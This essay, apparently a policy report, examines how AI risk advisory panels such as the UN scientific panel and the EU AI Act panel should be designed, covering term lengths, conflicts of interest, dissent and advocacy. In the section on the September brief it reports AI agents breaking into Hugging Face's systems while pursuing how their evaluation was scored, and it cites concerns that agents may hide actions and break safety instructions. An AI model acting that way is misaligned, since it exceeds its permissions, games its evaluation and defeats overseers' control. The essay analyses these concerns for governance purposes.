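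Thirty countries agreed at Bletchley to support the *International AI Safety Report*. According to the UK government, an interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition was ready for the Paris summit in February 2025, and neither industry nor governments influenced the content. Civil society groups and industry leaders commented on the drafts, and the chair and writers decided which comments to use. This gives the chair a good deal of influence, and Bengio has held the post from the beginning.

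The *International AI Safety Report* will probably be the first of these assessments that researchers can test for drift, because it has kept the same chair and its editions are comparable. The test will be difficult because AI systems changed so much between 2024 and 2026 that a much more alarming report could be accurate. Researchers would have to find a question on which the evidence barely changed and check whether the authors' confidence changed anyway.

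### What the co-chairs and officials add

The UN released the report with a press statement, a briefing and a web page, and most people will have learned of the findings from these rather than the report itself. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the co-chairs' statements. UN News (2026) quotes Guterres, and the panel's page for the *Preliminary Report* summarizes its "central warning". The table sets the quotes and summary beside the closest passages in the report.

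| Subject | The panel's report | Statements about the report |
|---|---|---|
| Control over AI | "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" | Bengio: science "cannot guarantee" that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm" |
| Benefits | They are "real but conditional on policy and institutional choices" | Ressa: on the present path, "humanity will fail to realize the gains it promises" |
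| Safeguards | AI development is "already exceeding risk mitigation and governance capacity" | The panel's web page: current safeguards "cannot keep pace" |
| What governments should do | AI agents are a change that "demands action" | Guterres: "do not wait" |

Bengio stays fairly close to the text. Although an AI system can break an instruction without causing a catastrophe, the panel also writes that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Ressa goes further, presenting a conditional statement as a forecast. The web page changes a statement about the present into a claim about what safeguards can do at all.

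These small steps all make the message more alarming, and later accounts tend to leave them out. A Reuters article in Business Standard, *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), attributed to the whole panel the warning that nothing guarantees against catastrophic harm. Gill, who coordinates the secretariat, said in a United Nations press release that the realities in the report were now "independently verified". That claims too much, because the panel reviews other people's research and runs no tests of its own.

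The co-chairs were more careful when reporters pressed them for policies. At the launch, one reporter asked why the panel had not called for an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that the panel's role was not to make recommendations, which would make its work "very politicized", according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the briefing. Ressa said the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it prescribed nothing. When she suggested that citizens could put pressure on governments that ignored the evidence, she said she was not speaking as a panel chair. She was right to make that distinction, although few listeners will remember it.

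Ressa also gave the panel's best answer to the charge that it exaggerates. With 40 scientists from different backgrounds, she said, "you don't drift toward the most alarming claim", because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This fits research on polarization, in which mixed groups tend to converge, and Brysse and colleagues' argument that climate scientists erred towards restraint. But Ressa also described the contents as "the minimum we all agree on", whereas according to the report, members need not agree with every point. Readers therefore can't tell which findings all 40 accept.

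### The September brief on loss of control

The panel's first thematic brief came out on 21 September 2026, as heads of government gathered in New York for the General Assembly. It covered a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

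The panel's default interpretation of the incident is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not advancing as fast as capabilities. Its more serious interpretation is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel finds that stopping this incident gives "no assurance" that people can reliably control such agents. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI will remain controllable.

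That describes an uncertain danger carefully, but the same announcement also includes the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is much broader than a single incident can support. Bengio says in it that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it came together in a real system. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in and concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. That goal is misaligned, since nobody wanted the agents to break into another company to pursue it, but it is narrower than some readers will imagine.

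Another member, the Australian engineer Qinghua Lu, says in the announcement that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", and points to incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine. This is a recommendation, though a mild one that few safety engineers would dispute. The panel's own finding is more modest, since the brief, according to the announcement, reviews practical approaches already used in other high-risk sectors.

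New evidence explains better than drift why the September material is more urgent than the July report. In July the panel had written that AI systems broke safety instructions "in laboratory settings", and by September it had a case outside the laboratory. The September document is also a thematic brief, and Oweke notes that such briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel released this one as an "advance unedited version". If the panel does drift, its briefs may show it first, because members write them quickly about events already in the news.

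### Critics who want opposite things

The week after the report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel had not shown that it was independent. They object that it published no declarations of members' interests and no figures for what each donor gave, but they say these omissions are not evidence of capture. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the project.

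Tucker and colleagues have a strong case when they complain that the report presents a "smoothed broad consensus." The General Assembly wanted the panel to synthesize the evidence, and the panel describes its task as documenting both consensus and disagreement among scientists. The panel does report conflicting studies, as on jobs, but it rarely says where its own members disagreed or how confident they are in a finding. If a later report makes a firmer statement, it will therefore be hard to tell whether the evidence improved or a few doubters left the panel.

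Tucker and colleagues also think the panel puts too much stress on catastrophic risk and the most advanced models and too little on the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this mirrors the research interests of some prominent members. The table of contents only partly supports this criticism. Of the eight headings under which the panel summarizes the evidence, one concerns AI agents and loss of control, and another the difficulty of testing advanced models. Four deal with who controls AI, who has access to it and who benefits, and two with misinformation and human rights.

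The choice of subject for the first brief supports them better. In July the panel had listed possible subjects, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance. The list was open-ended, but it did not include loss of control. The Hugging Face incident was a good reason to change plans, but it was also the kind of event that the panel's best-known member had spent years warning about. The subjects of the next few briefs will be more informative than the subject of the first.

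Eryk Salvaggio objects that the UN panel is too lenient on AI companies. In 2019 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, defined AI as working towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped that phrase in 2023. The EU's AI Act kept a reference to systems being "designed to operate" with some autonomy, while the UN panel writes only that AI systems "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argues that the definition no longer mentions the people who build AI, and that Bengio's concern with existential risk helps to explain why.

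The wording did change, and a definition can frame a debate without anyone noticing. But the OECD removed "human-defined" nearly two years before the panel existed, so Bengio's outlook can't explain the trend. Elsewhere in the report, the panel writes that the main drivers of harm are "design and deployment decisions". Salvaggio quotes that line with approval but says that much of the rest of the report undermines it. At the launch, Bengio said that AI is "not some God-given thing" and that people develop it under rules they can change.

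Other critics think the panel was too timid. The Manushya Foundation, an advocacy group, complains that the panel described deaths linked to AI companions but would not name the pursuit of profit as the cause. Such critics are asking for more advocacy, which would break the panel's mandate.

The security blog flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* charges more specifically that the panel left out contrary evidence. The report has a two-page box on Mythos, an Anthropic model that found many unknown flaws in widely used software. According to the blog, the security company AISLE had reproduced Anthropic's showcase examples in April with eight freely available models, which would suggest that the ability was less exclusive than the panel implies. The reproduction doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, because finding a flaw that someone has already announced may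 be much easier than discovering it. But the panel could have mentioned the dispute in a sentence. Tucker and colleagues argue more generally that the panel criticizes developers for assessing themselves and then relies heavily on the developers' evidence.

Haste may explain some of this. The same box describes a "1,000% surge" in security fixes for the Firefox browser, from between 20 and 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, but those figures imply a rise of at least 1,300%. An author trying to alarm readers would probably not have understated the increase, so this is more likely a slip made under deadline pressure.

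The American government objected to the panel's existence before it had written anything. When the General Assembly voted in February, Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence and said that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. The panel has no power to dictate anything, but the passage in which it promotes a UN platform will have confirmed the suspicion that scientific advice would lead to a larger role for the UN.

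Criticism from opposite sides doesn't prove that the panel is balanced. Tucker and Salvaggio could both be right, since the panel could overstate the danger from future systems and also understate companies' responsibility for present ones.

The panel seems not to have answered these critics point by point, though its *FAQ* addresses some of their concerns. The *FAQ* says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings, which answers Tucker and colleagues' question about whether governments filter the text. On conflicts of interest, it says only that members must disclose them. Members have also promised, as UN "experts on mission", not to take instructions from any government or other source. These statements and promises do not specify what happens when a Meta employee helps to draft a passage about Meta, or how many members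 must object before the panel records a disagreement.

### The European Union's panel

The scientific panel under the EU's AI Act is a different kind of body. It helps the European Commission's AI Office enforce the law on general-purpose models, the large systems behind chatbots and agents. It has up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. If members suspect that such a model poses a serious risk across the EU, they can send the office a "qualified alert", after which the Commission may investigate. They also advise on which models count as posing systemic risk, according to the European Commission's (2025) call for applicants.

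The conflict-of-interest rules are much stricter than the UN's. Under the regulation that set up the panel, members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and their declarations of interest should be public (European Commission, 2025). The four members of the UN panel who work for American technology companies would therefore be ineligible. The European Commission also requires experts to update their declarations when circumstances change, and the AI Office can dismiss those who break the rules. Unlike the UN panel, this one therefore can't include the people who know the leading models best.

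The EU panel is less independent of its sponsor. The Commission chooses the members and decides after two years whether to keep them, so they have a reason to please it. Under the European Commission's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025), members adopt their own rules by a simple majority, but only on a proposal from the secretariat and with its agreement.

Alerts are also a form of action, since they can lead to an investigation. A panel that issued many would be carrying out its legal role and would not have drifted into advocacy. Alerts could still help researchers detect drift. Each concerns a particular model at a particular time, so researchers could check whether members apply the same standard to similar models years apart. Consensus reports of 40 pages are much harder to compare in this way.

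### Federal advice in the United States

American federal bodies on AI have been more exposed to changes of government. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security created an AI Safety and Security Board, whose 22 members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. In January 2025, on the Trump administration's first day, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. The board's members had clear commercial interests in its advice, but they served for only nine months.

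The National AI Advisory Committee has a firmer legal basis because Congress required it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, but the commerce secretary still appoints its members. A statute can therefore preserve a committee while each administration changes its members, as happened repeatedly with the EPA's clean air committee.

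## Which terms and formats would suit a panel on AI risk?

The UN General Assembly can review its AI panel's mandate in 2027 and must refill all 40 seats in February 2029, so governments still have time to change the panel's rules. They can borrow rules from drug and climate panels, but AI's differences from those subjects affect how long members should serve.

### How AI differs from drugs and climate

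Knowledge of AI goes out of date much faster. The July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become 35 to 500 times as long during a three-year term. This is only a weak reason for short terms, because even a one-year term would span about two or three doublings, so turnover alone can't keep a panel current. Members keep up by continuing to do research, and their ability to spot a badly designed test lasts much longer than their knowledge of a particular model.

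Much of the evidence on AI risk comes from the developers. Drug companies also run the trials that FDA committees judge, but AI developers largely design their own safety tests as well, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. This favours longer terms, because a member who has read the test results for three generations of a company's models may notice when an awkward test is missing from the fourth. But long service could also make members too friendly with a company, or too interested in working there. Short terms wouldn't remove the risk that members want jobs at the company, because people who are about to leave have more reason to think about their next job.

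Independent experts are scarce. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, so many of the people who know the models best work for those companies. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told the European Commission that advanced expertise on those risks is scarce worldwide. The UN had over 2,600 applicants, so it won't run out of willing people, but probably few of them both know the leading models closely and have no ties to the companies. This scarcity also favours longer terms, since short terms use up the available experts faster.

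Many AI experts have also taken strong public positions on how dangerous AI is, as both of the panel's co-chairs had before they joined. Changing term lengths does little about views members already hold. Short terms limit how long one camp can dominate, but they also give the appointing authority more chances to choose which camp does.

The best argument for a permanent panel is that AI incidents call for quick advice. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN opened nominations on 25 September 2025, and the members first met on 3 March 2026, more than five months later. An ad hoc panel recruited at that pace after the July break-in at Hugging Face would have first met in December, whereas the standing panel published its brief on 21 September. A minister can assemble five people much faster, but only by skipping open nominations.

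### Forty members on three-year terms

If the UN reappoints nobody in 2029, the panel will have no experienced members on 12 February, a day after having 40 with three years' experience each. If about a third of the terms ended each year instead, 13 or 14 members would leave each time and 26 or 27 would stay, roughly half of them with one year's experience and half with two.

Staggered terms keep the panel's average experience between one year and two, so newcomers never have to write a report by themselves. When all terms end together, the average climbs from zero to three years and then drops back to zero. Over a full cycle, average experience is 18 months under either arrangement.

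A two-term limit would cap service at six years. If half of the members finishing a first term were reappointed, about nine people would leave each year and 31 would stay. But if the UN, like EFSA, didn't count part-terms of less than 18 months toward the limit, someone who first served out a departing member's term could stay for almost seven and a half years.

The UN could stagger the panel's terms in 2029 by drawing lots to give some members one year, some two and some three. If it reappointed all the founding members this way and kept the two-term limit, they would leave in 2030, 2031 and 2032, after four, five or six years.

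The table compares four designs. The last is a hypothetical mixed panel, with a small permanent core and temporary authors. The fourth column gives the number of changeovers before a hostile appointing authority has chosen a majority, assuming it reappoints nobody and can't dismiss anyone early.

| Design | Who stays at a changeover | Fresh knowledge | Changeovers to a hostile majority | Dependence on the secretariat |
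|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 members, single three-year terms ending together | Nobody | 40 newcomers every three years | One | Very high after each changeover |
| 40 members, three-year terms, a third ending each year, two-term limit | At least 26 | About 9 to 13 newcomers a year | Two | Moderate |
| 40 members, single six-year terms, a sixth ending each year | 33 or 34 | 6 or 7 newcomers a year | Four | Low |
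| Core of 12 on single six-year terms, with temporary authors | 10 of the 12 | New authors for each report | Four, for the core | Low if the core picks the authors, high if the staff do |

A single six-year term seems better than two three-year terms. The maximum service is the same, but members don't have to please the appointing authority halfway through to be reappointed. The drawbacks are that a poor member stays for six years and that some busy researchers will refuse such a long commitment.

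Long terms don't protect members if the authority can dismiss them, as the White House did with the National Science Board. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a body to judge whether AI companies can show who has the power to stop a dangerous system. Its members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only their fellow members could remove them. Ministers couldn't remove anyone, but a majority of members could use that power to expel a dissenter, so the rules should list the grounds for removal.

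The UN panel is less exposed to a single hostile minister because the whole General Assembly appoints its members, though the secretary-general alone proposes the list.

### Proposals for dividing the work

The most detailed published design, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), came out of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative while governments were still negotiating the UN panel. It proposed three layers. A council of 40 governments would serve three-year terms. An expert committee of 15 to 20 people would write the annual report. Four working groups, each with 15 to 20 outside experts, would cover AI's capabilities and risks, its impacts, access to it, and its use in development. The experts would serve two-year terms, which the UN could renew.

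Morse and colleagues expected the workload to drive some experts out early. They therefore wanted each working group to have an organization as vice-chair, whose staff would know how the group had written its last report. For the group on risks, they suggested Britain's AI safety institute, which had helped to produce the first *International AI Safety Report*. This would preserve knowledge, but it would also make the vice-chair in effect a second secretariat, giving one government's staff lasting influence over a group whose members kept changing.

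The council of governments would approve the experts and the final report. Any government could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40. One country would find it much harder to weaken a finding than at the IPCC, where all delegates must accept each line of a summary. But 14 governments voting together could withhold approval of the whole report, and experts hoping for a second term would have a reason to avoid displeasing the council. The General Assembly chose to give governments no say in the text, which protects the panel's assessments better but gives governments less reason to feel bound by them.

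*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows the European Commission to appoint a lead author and two contributors from the EU panel's members for each task, after consulting the chair. Members can also start work on their own initiative. The chair's two-year term can be renewed only once, although ordinary members have no such limit.

The same rules deal with outdated knowledge in a small way. The Commission's draft proposed replacing dismissed members from a reserve list of earlier applicants. The Future of Life Institute objected that this would limit access to the most up-to-date expertise, and asked for a new call for applications each time. The final version keeps the reserve list but lets the Commission issue a new call "where necessary". That is a reasonable compromise, since a list can be up to two years old but a call takes months.

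Other proposals would change who convenes the experts. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) would give the job to a leading AI research conference and borrow procedures from the IPCC. A conference is harder for a minister to control than a government panel, but many NeurIPS attendees work for AI companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for a broad UN panel on risks and benefits alongside a separate report on the risks of advanced AI. Governments now have both. Comparing the two assessments can expose mistakes in each, but this would work better if they had different chairs.

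### A small core with temporary authors

A mixed design is meant to combine a standing panel's institutional memory with an ad hoc panel's current knowledge. A small permanent core would choose the questions, set the rules for grading evidence and keep records of past decisions. Temporary teams would write the reports and then dissolve.

Parts of this design already exist. The IPCC recruits new author teams for each cycle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a chair, a team of writers and an advisory panel, nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, that gives only technical feedback. The AI Policy Lab (2025), the Swedish group whose researchers later criticized the UN panel's first report, recommended flexible thematic groups, rotating leadership, a small secretariat and a separate board for oversight and peer review.

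A mixed panel could also take less of its experts' time. Suppose it has a core of 12 members and publishes three briefs a year, each written by eight authors over four months. Each year, the authors would contribute eight person-years of part-time service and the core 12, for a total of 20, half that of a 40-member panel. More people take part, but most can return to their own research within months, which matters because their knowledge goes stale so quickly.

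The greatest danger is that the core keeps choosing the same authors. In the IPCC's mitigation reports, a well-connected group has returned cycle after cycle even though every author team is officially new. An open call for each brief would help, as would a rule that at most a third of its authors can have written for the panel in the previous two years. Someone outside the core should pick the reviewers, so that the core doesn't choose both who writes a conclusion and who checks it.

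The UN would also find a core of 12 hard to defend politically, because many more countries want a voice. It could instead keep all 40 members and let them recruit temporary authors. The current rules let the panel form working groups and consult outside experts informally, but this gives outsiders a much smaller role than writing the first draft.

### Interests and recorded dissent

Some of the most useful rules concern disclosure of interests rather than length of service. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish each member's interests, and note that practice varies among other bodies. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of individual declarations. The WHO discloses interests before meetings and reports, while the IPCC keeps its forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. The European Medicines Agency's method suits AI best, because so many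 experts have worked with AI companies that outsiders need to see each expert's ties. Declarations should also list members' open letters and campaigns, since a public position may influence a member more than a small shareholding.

Disclosure also protects good work. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report even if its panel is fully competent.

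Tucker and colleagues also want a standing committee to decide when a member must withdraw from a discussion (recusal). *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes unusually exact recusal rules for a panel of five to seven people who would check confidential evidence behind safety claims. Members would have to withdraw if they had written a paper with the people under review in the past five years, taken money from those people's organization in the past two, had a close relative working there, or owned more of its shares than an ordinary index fund would give them.

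Such rules work well when the question concerns one company. A Meta employee on the UN panel could easily sit out a passage about Meta. But most of the panel's findings concern advanced AI in general, and a member who withdrew from them all would have little left to do. For broad assessments, the sponsor has to decide how many company employees it wants when it appoints members. Morse and colleagues would have allowed none on the main committee and up to three in each working group. Companies could also comment on drafts of the annual report through an industry council, which could add footnotes if its members agreed unanimously. That would give the panel inside knowledge, and companies a say, without giving their employees a vote on the annual report. The four employees of American technology companies on the UN panel are full members.

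Recording dissent would help readers now and make drift easier to detect later. Tucker and colleagues ask the panel to explain what counts as consensus, present competing views and state how confident it is in each finding. Morse and colleagues also want reports to include "all credible positions", although someone must still decide which ones are credible.

A panel's reports would be much more informative if they stated how many members endorse each finding. Suppose that 31 of 40 members endorse a finding in 2027 and 38 endorse a similar one in 2030. If the nine doubters are still on the panel and seven have changed their minds, researchers can ask what new evidence persuaded them. If seven doubters left and supporters replaced them, the change came from turnover. Names would help researchers distinguish these cases, but publishing them at once could expose members to pressure from governments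 and employers. The panel could instead publish the count immediately and the names a few years later.

Periodic reviews can use these records, but the panel shouldn't review itself. When the IPCC (2026) reviewed its own principles, it collected suggestions from its executive committee, had the secretariat compile them and presented them to the Bureau. Insiders know where the rules cause trouble, but they are less likely than outsiders to propose limits on their own influence. Outside reviewers could check how well a sample of the UN panel's old findings had held up. Reviews every five or six years would be better than reviews before each renewal vote, when members have the strongest reason to please governments.

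### What a chair may say

On 14 September 2026, a council of experts that included Yoshua Bengio published *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, as Rosenbacke and colleagues describe. One of its five urgent objectives was resilience to AI crises. A week later, the UN panel that Bengio co-chairs published its brief on one such crisis, the Hugging Face incident. An expert can properly both recommend policies and serve on an assessment panel, but anyone who read the two documents that week would struggle to separate the panel's findings from its co-chair's policies.

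The simplest rule is that chairs must keep to what the panel has agreed when they speak for it, and must say so when they speak for themselves. Disclaimers are easily forgotten, though, and newspapers will still call Bengio the UN panel's co-chair, just as Richard Garwin's audiences knew that he had advised the president.

A stricter rule would forbid chairs to promote any policy. That would be clear, but it might deter the people whose reputations make governments listen. A better compromise would restrict what chairs do inside the panel. A chair campaigning for a policy could let someone else lead any brief that bears on it. Two members who hadn't drafted the report could compare the press release, including the chairs' quotes, with the report's text. In July that check might have caught the change from saying that safeguards were failing to keep pace to saying that they "cannot" keep pace.

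Chairs should serve for less time than members. The 2010 review of the IPCC proposed a single term for its chair. The UN could let members serve for six years but limit each co-chair to three.

Tony Oweke notes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that governments left the panel's procedures to its leaders. But the co-chairs shouldn't write the rules about their own statements. At the least, all 40 members should vote on those rules.

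### Separate bodies for assessment and recommendation

A panel will find it easier to avoid recommending policies if another group has that job. The UN had such a group in 2023 and 2024, a temporary advisory body that proposed both the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue but has since dissolved. The panel now assesses the evidence and governments discuss it at the Dialogue, but neither has the job of turning the findings into detailed policy options. This gap may help explain why the panel's first report includes sentences such as "legal incentives are needed".

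The UN could convene a temporary policy group after each annual report, with different members. It would set out several options, say who would gain and lose from each, and recommend one if governments asked. The scientific panel could then check the group's account of the evidence without judging its recommendation. Senior judges on Sweden's Council on Legislation similarly say publicly whether a bill is legally sound, but they can't stop parliament from passing it.

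The separation between assessment and policy would never be complete. As Jasanoff argues, the panel would still make value judgments when it decided how much evidence to demand. A policy group could also quote only the findings it liked. But governments would at least know which body to blame for a bad assessment or a bad policy.

### The case against silencing experts

Rules against advocacy can do harm if they keep experts quiet about a grave danger. If missing a catastrophe would be 50 times as bad as taking a needless precaution, the precaution is worth taking when the chance of catastrophe is above about 2%. Members who wait until they think disaster is more likely than not would then speak far too late. Governments should decide how much risk to accept, but they can do that only if the panel tells them about unlikely dangers as well as likely ones.

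The need for consensus already makes panels cautious. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants liked the idea of an IPCC for AI but worried about copying the IPCC's weaknesses. They thought its need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk, and that an AI panel would face similar pressure because developers have strong commercial reasons to play down the dangers of their products. Barring panel members from speaking out would make this pressure more one-sided, because the companies could still speak freely.

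Secrecy also has drawbacks. When Nixon's advisers kept their doubts about missile defence confidential, officials could claim more scientific support than they had. A strict ban on members speaking publicly could also shrink the small pool of independent AI experts available to the panel, because the most worried would refuse to join.

A panel can issue a warning without advocating a policy. The central finding of the UN Scientific Panel on AI in September was that stopping one incident does not prove reliable control. That is alarming, but it is still assessment, because it describes what the evidence supports and leaves the response to governments. A call to halt the training of agents like those involved would have been advocacy, however good the reasons.

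The remaining difficulty is how a member can warn of a danger that the others don't accept. The EU panel can issue formal warnings, called qualified alerts, but each needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. A lead author needs the support of only a third of the members to request information from a developer. The UN could set a similar threshold for warnings and let, say, ten of its panel's 40 members publish one under their own names, with a reply from the rest. A false alarm would then do less damage to the panel's credibility, and a correct warning would be on the record before the majority accepted it.
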